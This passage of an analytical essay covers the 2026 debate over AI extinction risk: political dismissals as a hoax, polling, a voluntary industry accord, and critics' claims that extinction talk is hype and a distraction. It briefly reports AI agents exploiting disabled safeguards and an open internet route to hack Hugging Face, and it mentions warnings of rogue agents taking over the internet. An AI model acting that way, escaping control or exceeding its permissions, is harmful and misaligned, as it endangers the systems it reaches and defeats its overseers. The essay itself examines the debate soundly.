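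By 9 September, a senior former colleague of Coxon's had publicly agreed with him, according to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, wrote that its staff really do believe AI could kill all humans, and put the chance at more than 10 per cent within ten years. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the federal government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, warned that fast progress could bring an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10 per cent was a "not unreasonable" estimate of the risk of extinction. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* collects these statements.

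They do not all support the same claim. Coxon had described what people inside the companies believe, and Hubinger and Marks were in a position to confirm it. That is good evidence of sincerity, which the charge of a hoax disputes, but weaker evidence of the danger. Hubinger's ten-year timeframe also extends well past the end of the decade.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, rejected the warning on Thursday 10 September. He said it was easy to get caught up in "this sort of doom loop" and that Coxon had gathered existing fears into one well-written tweet. He thought free markets and cooperation between industry and government could limit the harm. The Pentagon was itself in court with Anthropic over limits on military use of its models, and Michael told reporters that it had already moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work elsewhere. Still, he described people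 alarming one another rather than inventing a threat.

Sacks gave two responses that week that are hard to reconcile. On X he wrote that Anthropic must pause its planned public offering until someone could investigate Coxon's claims. On *All-In*, he and his co-hosts suggested that the reaction was a coordinated "psyop" (psychological operation) connected with the coming elections and the threat that open-source AI posed to the big companies. Investors would need an investigation if the claims might be true, but there would be much less to investigate if the claims were part of a psyop.

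On Saturday 12 September Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower development of the most capable models. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns* highlighted his warning that swarms of rogue agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him.

By the next day Sacks had answered that Anthropic and OpenAI were the frontier, so the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, he objected to what the companies wanted along with a slowdown. He said they should stop asking for an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel" and for an approval process that would replace product liability, the law that lets injured people sue a manufacturer. The conservative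 site Townhall approved of his answer in an article headlined *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026).

This was a better argument than the psyop claim because it included a test: people who are truly afraid of what they are building can stop. OpenAI had in fact paused parts of its training for two weeks after the July attack, so a company can slow down without permission. But if one company stops alone, its competitors can keep going. If the danger comes from whoever builds a dangerous system first, one company's restraint adds little safety, and antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors to hold back. Liability works well when a faulty product injures some customers, because the survivors can sue, but courts could not award damages after an extinction.

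On Monday 14 September, Trump wrote six posts about AI on Truth Social, his social media site. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) quotes him calling AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" a "HOAX". He called himself the "Hoax Buster" and said the story was "even wilder than the RUSSIA, RUSSIA, RUSSIA HOAX", meaning the investigations into his 2016 campaign. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers pleased only China. RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) reports that he also called opponents of the technology "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers" and accused Amodei of "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'".

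The same day, Trump called Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference run by Sacks's podcast. Huang put him on speakerphone, and Trump told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over". Huang agreed that there was too much alarm. Nvidia sells the chips used in AI data centers, so its sales would suffer if AI companies slowed down.

Sacks used a milder word in an interview with CBS News around the same time: "I think this is becoming a panic." CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* reported that he thought fears of AI harming people were overblown. Rozen (2026), in *Trump adviser Sacks says AI fears driven by ‘fear-mongering playbook’*, reported that on 16 September he told a Politico event that "this fear-mongering playbook" was familiar, and blamed advocacy campaigns and the media for public concern. Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks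 paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reported that he suggested Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated".

### Calling it a panic and a hoax at once

Within a few days, Sacks had described the alarm as both a panic and something that somebody had arranged. The two descriptions are compatible if cynical organisers are frightening the public, as "fear-mongering" implies. The charge then depends on showing that the organisers are insincere. Help with publicity would not show this, because sincere people hire publicists too. An operation timed for the 2026 elections also does not explain why Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak about the same danger. Lichtenberg counted at least five prominent resignations or joint statements about safety since 2023.

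He also had two explanations for why Coxon's post spread so much further, neither of which requires an organiser. One is that voters had turned against data centers. Polls showed majority opposition emerging in February and March 2026, so by September many people were ready to hear bad news about AI companies. The other is what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein called an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, then repeat it, so others hear it more often. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. If that happened, Sacks had some reason to say "panic" but none to say "orchestrated", and the 100 million views are not evidence that Coxon was right.

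Trump's posts contradict Sacks's main claim, that the companies want rules because rules would protect them from competition. Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". The two accounts cannot both be true of the same regulation. If Trump is right that the rules would ruin the companies, a selfish motive for requesting them is much harder to find, and the simplest remaining explanation is that the companies mean what they say. They could still be expecting only weak rules, or want credit for asking.

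Trump seems to have meant "hoax" as an accusation, because he also alleged a conspiracy and called the conspirators traitors. He may have meant the word less literally. Rozen noted that he often uses it for claims he disputes, and Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, listed examples that include climate change, his impeachments, the Epstein files and the rising cost of living. On that reading, he was only predicting that AI will not destroy the world.

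Trump's administration had also acted as though there were dangers to guard against. In the same posts, he took credit for stopping Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things, and in June the government had temporarily restricted foreign access to one of the company's models. These statements and actions don't amount to admitting a risk of extinction, since a government can worry about hackers and spies without believing in an AI takeover. But they do mean that "all other things bad" was too broad even by his own standards.

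### Commentators and politicians

Josh Hammer's column on the AI moral panic also appeared that September. Hammer agreed with the White House about the size of the danger, but he used the sociologists' term "moral panic" rather than Trump's "hoax". He left open whether the industry leaders he blamed believe their own warnings, which makes his position easier to defend than Trump's.

Michael Lind compared the alarm about AI to Covid, as Andreessen had in 2023. The comparison is strange for anyone who claims the threat is imaginary, since the World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. People who speak of a "Covid panic" usually mean that governments did too much, for too long, about a real disease. Applied to AI, this means that frightened governments may adopt measures whose drawbacks nobody has assessed, and may be slow to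 lift them. Concerned researchers can accept that point, which doesn't show that extinction is unlikely. The comparison also reminds some readers that experts had warned of a pandemic for years before Covid arrived.

Several politicians across party lines did not accept the label. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, called the risk "scary as hell", though that does not commit him to any particular law. Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, pointed to the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would set up oversight of advanced models. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 (2026), in *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待*, reported that both Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist well to the right of Cruz, were calling for federal action. Concern from people with such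 different politics makes a hoax less plausible.

### What voters thought

Polls from just before the posts were mixed for the White House. In UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026), released on the day Trump posted, 57 per cent of Americans said he had handled AI poorly, up seven points from March, and 23 per cent said he had handled it well. Even Republicans opposed a data center in their own community, by 52 per cent to 18. But voters trusted Republicans slightly more than Democrats on AI in a New York Times/Siena poll published the next morning, according to Rothschild's *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (2026).

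Three polls taken afterwards report answers by party. *Trump and AI* surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on 15 and 16 September, YouGov polled for *The Economist* from 18 to 21 September, and Reuters/Ipsos published its results on 7 October.

| Answer | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put safety ahead of innovation in AI | 80% | 77% | 73% | *Trump and AI* (2026) |
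| Disapprove of Trump's handling of AI policy | 86% | 50% | 18% | *Trump and AI* |
| Call the risks of AI "very serious" | 53% | 45% | 29% | YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) |
| Want stricter government regulation | 80% | not reported | 61% | International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026) |

None of these pollsters asked the same question of each party before and after 14 September, so their polls can't show whether the posts changed any minds. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, of 22 September, had Democrats well ahead on the issue, but it came from a different pollster with a different sample, so it doesn't prove a swing. The figures do show that most Republicans wanted caution after their president had called the fear a hoax. In the mid-September survey, 77 per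 cent of Republicans approved of Trump's work as president, but only 40 per cent approved of his handling of AI, and 42 per cent could not say. According to 商傳媒, a third of Republicans in the October poll thought his administration was not taking the risks seriously enough.

Many people were still alarmed weeks later. In a late September poll reported in International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026), more than half of respondents said that slowing AI down would be good. By 8 October, 64 per cent of respondents in another poll said that AI was developing too fast, according to AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

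Numbers like these would satisfy two of the sociologists' criteria for a moral panic, concern and consensus, but they don't show whether the concern is disproportionate. They also suggest that if Sacks's network set out to frighten people about rogue machines, it was not the main influence on their views. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52 per cent of respondents worried more about people using AI to do harm, and 33 per cent worried more about AI agents acting on their own. In the October poll, 84 per cent saw AI as a threat to American workers, while 62 per cent worried that it could escape control and endanger humanity's future.

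### The accord of 29 September

Fifteen days after the posts, Trump invited the heads of the AI companies to the White House and signed an agreement with them, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Amodei, Musk, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Greg Brockman of OpenAI all signed it. The companies promised to adopt "robust internal controls", hire an independent auditor to check whether they work, and set up a board committee to read the auditor's reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes a line in the agreement that allows for these steps to become law "over time".

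Trump called the voluntary agreement "morally binding", but it sets no penalty for a company that breaks it. He told reporters, "They're going to be policing each other," according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. He planned a board of about ten people to oversee the agreement. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, concluded that the United States would stick with self-regulation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump had also told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

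Outside audits make more sense as a response to voters five weeks before the midterm elections than as a response to a hoax. The Associated Press reporters described the meeting as an attempt to address Americans' fears. The result is close to what Sacks had wanted all along, since it includes no regulator, approval process or queue. Amodei, standing with the others, said that the technology "has very real risks" and that ways to deal with them were "still under discussion".

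Other governments were less inclined to call the danger imaginary. Euronews' *Enter the hoax buster* (2026) reported Trump's posts alongside calls for guardrails from Europe and China. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that humans must always keep control of AI and warned that it might soon improve itself without human direction. An essay in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that runaway self-improvement by AI could threaten human survival, the fear that Trump called a hoax. Beijing might well still welcome an American slowdown, as Trump said.

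## The AI ethics critics' case that extinction talk is hype and a distraction

On 14 September 2026, the day Trump called the fear of AI a hoax, three writers who share little else with him also attacked that fear in print. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argued that talk of existential risk helps executives avoid addressing known harms, whatever the executives believe. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, complained that the press was obsessed with doomsday while American regulators had stopped functioning. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, wrote that the real dangers of AI "require urgent legislation", and named fraud, deepfakes, child abuse images and the copying of artists' work.

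AI ethics critics like these agree with Trump and Andreessen that people should not worry about extinction, but disagree with them on nearly everything else. Trump said AI needed no guardrail except a strong president. Andreessen's manifesto listed "tech ethics" among its enemies, alongside "existential risk". The ethics critics think AI already does serious harm, and they want more regulation of the companies that build it.

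The critics make four claims about extinction warnings: the warnings advertise AI companies' products, draw attention away from present harms, let the companies choose which rules they face, and come from an ideology people should reject. Any of these claims could be true while the others are false.

### The reply to the pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause cited the 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots", which was about the harms of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Three days later, Gebru, Bender and two of their co-authors replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023). They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to help people tell real media from synthetic, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals.

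The letter had used their paper as evidence that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" could pose profound risks. Timnit Gebru, who had lost her job at Google in a dispute over the paper, replied that they had argued nearly the opposite. Computing's *'AI doom' letter sparks a backlash* quotes her saying that one of the biggest harms comes from claiming that language models have such intelligence. People who believe there is a mind behind the text trust it too readily. They also blame the machine when something goes wrong, although Gebru and colleagues say accountability lies "not with the artifacts but with their builders".

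The four authors named three present harms: companies exploit workers and take data to build their products, synthetic media spreads, and power becomes concentrated among a few people. They wanted laws that make companies disclose their training data and the design of their models, and hold them responsible for what their systems produce. They also wanted a say for the people most affected, such as migrants facing automated border checks and workers traumatised by filtering a chatbot's output. One of the four, Margaret Mitchell, said ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have", according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

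In their reply, Gebru and colleagues overstate their case when they say that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms. Two of the letter's questions were whether machines should "flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth" and whether people should automate away all the jobs. *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* makes the more precise complaint that misinformation, lost jobs and safety are all real risks, but "not in the way the letter implies". When Gebru and colleagues call the minds in the letter imaginary, they are judging the AI of early 2023, not arguing that a loss of control could never happen.

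### Warnings as advertising

In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who teaches the social study of technology at Virginia Tech, coined "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts that a company's product works as advertised and will transform the world, but says the change will be for the worse. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applied the idea to AI. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists "criti-hype" among the dismissive terms that concerned researchers resent, along with "fetish" and "spicy autocorrect".

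The linguist Emily Bender, who wrote the reply with three others, developed the argument in *The AI Con* (2025), written with the sociologist Alex Hanna. They argue that "boosters", who promise paradise, and "doomers" believe in the same fantasy. They say doomers promote AI safety with "fake scenarios", such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that turns everything into paperclips. According to Publishers Weekly, they think the AI project "has always been more fantasy than reality", and cite driverless taxis that need help from remote drivers.

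Bender and Hanna also doubt that doomers care about humanity as much as they say. In a passage that Eye quotes, they write that such people ought to be campaigning to cut carbon emissions, but "instead what we see is a mad dash towards ever-larger models" that use more and more energy. That is a reasonable complaint about executives who warn about AI while building it. It doesn't fit the people who signed the pause letter or joined PauseAI nearly as well, because a pause would stop the development of ever-larger models.

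The advertising charge has two parts. The first is that the warnings make the product look impressive, and they do. Ball remarks how powerful a technology must be if it could wipe out civilisation. The second is that the product is less powerful than the warnings suggest. A carmaker who warns that its new model is dangerous at 300 kilometres an hour is boasting, but only a test can show whether the car goes that fast. Vinsel's idea is therefore a reason to test claims about AI, and the tests have to use current systems. Bender and Hanna's book went to press in late 2024, and a hostile review, *"The AI Con" Con*, contends that the book's account of what AI can do would have fit the systems of 2020. AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so their ability to do that was not a "fantasy".

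Lennard suspected that frightening people about AI might bring companies money, but noted that AI shares had fallen during the September alarm.

### A panic from above

In their November 2026 paper, _What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?_, Luccioni and LaCroix turn the advertising charge into a theory of moral panic. They argue that the AI panic departs from Cohen's model in two ways. The people raising the alarm are the chief executives, leading scientists and investors of the AI companies, whereas Cohen's were usually outsiders to the thing they condemned. The folk devil is an imaginary, all-powerful version of a commercial product, whereas Cohen's was a group of young people. They write that industry elites have "actively cultivated and weaponised" the alarm while asking for money, subsidised energy and looser environmental rules so that they can build faster.

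They argue that the word "AI" helps the companies because it covers everything from small statistical programs to imagined superintelligence. Their example is climate change. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has told people who want a sustainable future to "lean into AI". But the AI most useful for climate science is mainly small predictive models, while the new data centers are for large language models, which use far more energy. On this account, protesters who treat "AI" as a single menace make the same mistake as Huang, and their protest becomes criti-hype because it confirms the companies' picture of AI's power.

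The theory explains why an industry might tolerate frightening talk about its own products, but it explains less well where the fear came from. Ball points out that Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014 and that Stephen Hawking made similar prophecies, long before companies were selling chatbots. Industry elites also disagree with one another. Huang told Trump's audience that there was too much alarm, and Andreessen has spent years attacking it. Jacob Coxon, whose post set off the September alarm, had resigned from his company.

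Luccioni and LaCroix define a moral panic as outrage that "far exceeds objective harms", so they need to estimate the harm to show that fear of AI catastrophe is a moral panic. They call the catastrophic scenarios speculative but do not estimate the danger. Some of their evidence about current AI is also old. They cite a study in which programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools, but it tested tools from early 2025.

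Ball and Bender have a related complaint about who gets to be an expert. Ball noticed that when Hinton defended Evan Hubinger's 10 per cent estimate on the BBC, the presenter said only "Wow. Oh my god." Nobody asked how Hubinger had reached that figure, which Ball thought he had plucked out of the air. Bode adds that AI researchers "are not sociologists, anthropologists, or historians". This complaint is a fair reason to discount a precise number. It also bears on the last step of the concerned researchers' argument, whether people could regain control, because that depends on institutions as well as machines. But AI researchers are the right people to ask about the second step, whether training reliably produces the aims that engineers intend.

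### Rogue machines or careless companies

The Hugging Face attack is the critics' best example of how talk of dangerous minds protects companies. News reports said that OpenAI's agents had "gone rogue". But the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Ball cites, said that OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking, and that its engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. She added that they could have turned it off at any time if they had been paying attention. Luccioni and LaCroix similarly say that the word "rogue" made a security failure look like a quirk of the machine, when ordinary law on negligence and product safety could have dealt with it.

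Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, had already set out the general form of this reasoning, which they call the Argument from Human Frailty:

1. AI can threaten humanity only if people are careless, greedy or malicious.
2. Reducing those failings would therefore reduce the threat.
3. There are good reasons to reduce them anyway.
4. So there is little need to spend much on studying a takeover by AI.

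They accept that better human conduct would prevent many harms, but reject the conclusion. To know which kinds of carelessness matter most, somebody has to study how a takeover might happen. And if every disaster counts as a human failure once you trace it back far enough, the claim that AI disasters are human failures is equally true of any other technology.

Melanie Mitchell's account of the attack is also compatible with the concerned researchers' fear. OpenAI made mistakes, and the agents exploited them to do things nobody had asked for. Her explanation makes OpenAI responsible, as the critics want, but it is less reassuring about the future because it means safety depends on engineers always paying attention.

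### Who chooses the rules

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, an article for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues that AI executives advertise huge future dangers so that present ones look small and only the companies seem able to control the technology. Kayser-Bril writes that even the nuclear industry never tried this, but argues that it serves the same end as an earlier strategy of American cigarette companies. In December 1953 the heads of several of those companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. AI executives who signed the letter calling for a pause in AI development then ignored the pause.

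Kayser-Bril's main example is the European Commission, which did not mention the collapse of society when it listed the risks of AI in 2021. In September 2023 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction, and seconds later praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. A few months later, he says, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

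The dates fit poorly with the claim that talk of extinction was meant to stop rules about present harms. European negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, three months after the speech. They kept its duties on present uses of AI and added the rules for general-purpose models. The Commission formally proposed to delay and loosen the Act only in November 2025, more than two years after the speech.

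Matt Stoller, who writes about monopolies, makes a similar charge about the United States in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* (2026). He says that AI executives "engineered a slow-motion panic" just as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and cheap Chinese models were undercutting everybody. He grants that AI is improving and that "some dangerous events have happened recently", but he worries that the people building AI will decide how to govern it. David Sacks also accuses the companies of wanting rules that suit them, but he concludes that there should be no federal regulator, whereas Stoller complains that governments are failing to govern powerful people.

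Stoller first published the essay on 11 September. Eighteen days later, Trump and the AI companies signed the accord under which the companies police one another, which is close to what Stoller had feared. But Trump had called the danger a hoax, so the companies did not get self-regulation by frightening him. An official who thinks AI is safe has even less reason to impose rules than one who was scared into trusting the experts.

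A company can also use talk of a distant danger to influence what lawmakers regulate. Bristow and colleagues describe how an executive who calls for rules on superintelligence looks responsible, while the company may escape rules on copyright, pay or privacy in the products it already sells. Luccioni and LaCroix would rather apply the laws that already cover every business, including negligence, consumer protection and antitrust, and add narrow ones where those fail. They mention a British law against AI models that generate child sexual abuse material and a Colorado law about automated hiring. Someone worried about extinction could support all of these laws, though none would do much to prevent a loss of control.

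### TESCREAL

In their reply to the pause letter, Gebru and colleagues attributed the talk of digital minds to longtermism, which they called "a dangerous ideology". Longtermists give people in the far future the same moral weight as people alive now. Since the future could hold trillions of people, some longtermists rank preventing extinction above almost anything else.

In 2024 Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres widened the charge to seven overlapping movements, which they called TESCREAL after the movements' initials. Roughly speaking, transhumanism is the hope of using technology to surpass human biology, extropianism is an optimistic 1990s branch of transhumanism, singularitarianism is the expectation that machine intelligence will soon transform everything, cosmism is the ambition to spread intelligence through space, and rationalism is an online community devoted to clearer reasoning.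 The last two are effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argued that these movements inspired the race to build artificial general intelligence and descend from twentieth-century eugenics. They also argued that engineers should build AI for defined tasks, because nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything.

Defenders of the movements answer that the acronym lumps together different ideas, and that anyone can study how to prevent a catastrophe without sharing the other beliefs of those who first worried about it. Bristow and colleagues, who report both sides, note that the critics themselves are unsure how many AI developers hold these views. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio became alarmed after decades of building the technology, not by way of the ideas the acronym covers.

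The five-step argument for fearing AI has no premise about trillions of future people. If the chance of extinction were one in a thousand, the expected loss among the eight billion people now alive would be eight million lives, which is enough to justify concern without longtermism. At one in a hundred million, the expected loss would be 80 lives, and only a longtermist would give it priority over AI that already harms people. So rejecting longtermism matters a good deal if the risk is minute, but very little if it is anywhere near Hubinger's estimate. Gebru and Torres's point about testing does not depend on the history of eugenics, and concerned researchers say something close to it themselves, that nobody has a reliable way to check what a general system will do.

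### The distraction argument

Critics who say that extinction talk "distracts" usually don't explain how. Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the argument from newspapers, blogs and a 2023 editorial in *Nature*. In their reconstruction, extinction talk distracts from real harms by raising hype and investment, letting executives dominate policy debates, turning companies' public statements towards the future, and leading politicians to write laws about AI that does not exist yet. They asked whether each effect occurs, whether extinction talk causes it, and whether it would distract from present problems.

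Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for this than extinction talk, and it also explains why more people became afraid. Executives have a large say in AI policy, as they do in most industries, but tobacco and energy executives gained theirs while playing down risks. Google withdrew an image generator after it produced historically false pictures, because the product was embarrassing the company. In 2024 Governor Newsom signed several Californian bills on deepfakes but vetoed SB 1047, which was meant to prevent catastrophic harm from AI.

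They concede that there could be some trade-off. A regulator with limited staff might focus on bias and make companies clean their training data, which would probably do nothing to stop a system with harmful aims. Their answer also rests on a handful of examples, mostly from 2023 and 2024, and one of the seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. They show only that critics have not proved the distraction claim, not that it is false.

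### Five headlines and 10,800 people

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction claim on the public. The two University of Zurich political scientists registered their hypotheses, then ran three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines with opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity, about its immediate harms, or about its benefits, except for a control group, which read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in wording would not affect the answers.

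Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be. If extinction talk distracts people, those who read the extinction headlines should be less worried about immediate harms than the control group.

| What participants rated | Experiment and scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
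| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
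| Impact of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The P value is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference, corrected here because the researchers tested many hypotheses. Researchers conventionally treat a value under 0.05 as a real effect. The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Six of the seven effects on immediate harms were in the opposite direction from the critics' prediction, though only one of those six was statistically clear.

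The exception is the drop of 0.42 in how significant people thought immediate harms would be, which almost reached the threshold. The drop makes intuitive sense, since a biased hiring program may seem minor to someone who has just read about the end of humanity, but it did not recur in the larger third experiment. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, a slightly weaker claim than the one in their title. Participants in every group also thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

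The finding does not come from people who fear extinction. Hoes used the phrase "sci-fi doom" when announcing it. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a reply from the concerned side, objects to the phrase but points out that any bias would have favored the opposite result.

Still, the experiments measured only the effect of reading five headlines once, compared with reading nothing. A newspaper editor who runs a story about extinction may drop one about surveillance, so readers never see the second story. Participants could also rate every danger highly, while a legislature with limited time has to choose among them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on treating AI as human, likewise accepts the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to public agendas, funding and regulators'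 attention.

A later test suggests that extinction talk had not worried the public enough to displace other concerns. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tried out messages on 1,063 people and concluded that warnings of extinction had not produced lasting public engagement. Messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raised concern more. The researchers work for advocacy and campaign groups, which want to know what moves people. They published the paper ten months before Coxon's post.

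### Legislators, funders and newsrooms

Lawmakers have kept working on present harms as alarm has grown. Joe Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023 at the height of that year's warnings, covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. A committee of the British House of Lords agreed with the critics that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. Lennard thought it suspicious that executives issued their warnings just as opposition to data centers and to AI in classrooms was growing, but the warnings did not stop that opposition. San Francisco halted the construction of data centers in October 2026, within a month of Coxon's post, and Luccioni and LaCroix list similar halts from New York to Thailand.

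None of this shows what lawmakers would have done without the warnings. The critics' strongest evidence is about summits and staff. Rishi Sunak's government built the first international AI summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, largely around extreme risks, although Swoboda and colleagues think that focus is natural for an international meeting. Bristow and colleagues report that AI ethics critics also complain that people worried about extinction have been better organised at placing sympathisers in influential jobs and recruiting students. Advisers who work on runaway AI have less time for problems such as hiring software.

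There is little evidence that work on existential risk has diverted money from AI ethics. Weiss-Blatt's count of more than $1 billion for existential risk work shows that the field is well funded, but not that it took the money from anyone. Much of it came from a foundation that chose causes by the standards of effective altruism and might well have funded work on malaria or farm animals instead. Swoboda and colleagues cite continued funding for AI ethics organisations as a sign that they were not displaced. The two camps dispute whether there is a funding imbalance at all, and nobody seems to have published a full comparison of grants.

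Stories compete for space in newsrooms, and frightening ones attract readers. Bode says that words such as "corruption" and "deregulation" were conspicuously absent from the September coverage, but this is an impression unsupported by a count. Product news may be a bigger competitor for space than extinction. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* describes a Reuters Institute study of British reporting on AI, from before ChatGPT, which found that more than half of the articles were about new industry products. If product launches already dominated coverage, stories about harm were short of space before the extinction stories arrived.

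### More than two camps

The distraction claim assumes that there are two groups, each worried about a different danger. Bristow and colleagues argue that this is a caricature. They collected published arguments rather than surveying people, and they withheld some references to avoid inflaming particular quarrels, which makes those points hard to check. Their list of disagreements is still useful. It includes whether AI will soon do most paid work, whether companies should release models for anyone to download, whether the power of AI companies threatens democracy, and how far anyone can still steer the technology. A person's position on one of these questions does not determine their position on the others, and accelerationists, security specialists and people outside the rich countries fit neither group.

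Bode ridicules the idea of software that gains "full human-level awareness", which the argument for concern does not require, and then warns that somebody could use AI to make a biological weapon or take down an energy grid. Many concerned researchers would call those catastrophic risks. Bristow and colleagues suggest that the real disagreement stems partly from different estimates of how likely AI is to escape control. Those estimates also affect many other disputes, including how urgent the problem is and how much money it deserves. People's values also differ, whatever odds they give. Researchers focused on extinction tend to prioritize the greatest number of people, including future ones, while the ethics critics give priority to people who are already badly off.

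The two groups nevertheless support many of the same policies, and both think that technology companies seldom take responsibility seriously. Some critics have said they would work with researchers worried about extinction only if those researchers acknowledged that talk of it benefits the companies, whether or not the danger is real.

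## How researchers who fear catastrophe answer the label

People who worry about the present harms of AI have also asked Yoshua Bengio to stop talking about catastrophe, because the subject would "suck all the air out of the room". Bengio declined in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, an essay from July 2024. He wrote that hardly anyone asks campaigners to stop discussing climate change because it might harm the discussion of child labour. He added that he would understand his critics' worry about adding noise to public debate if they had a strong argument that an AI catastrophe was impossible, but he had not heard one.

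Bengio demands that critics answer the argument. Other concerned researchers defend the fear itself, point to how many insiders share it, or complain that ridicule keeps people quiet. Their side also has a hostile label for its critics.

### Asking critics for an argument

Bengio's essay goes through the objections he heard in a year of debates, many of them with his friend Yann LeCun, another pioneer of modern AI. He concluded that many reassurances were intuitions of people who felt certain there was no danger but had "no convincing chain of reasoning".

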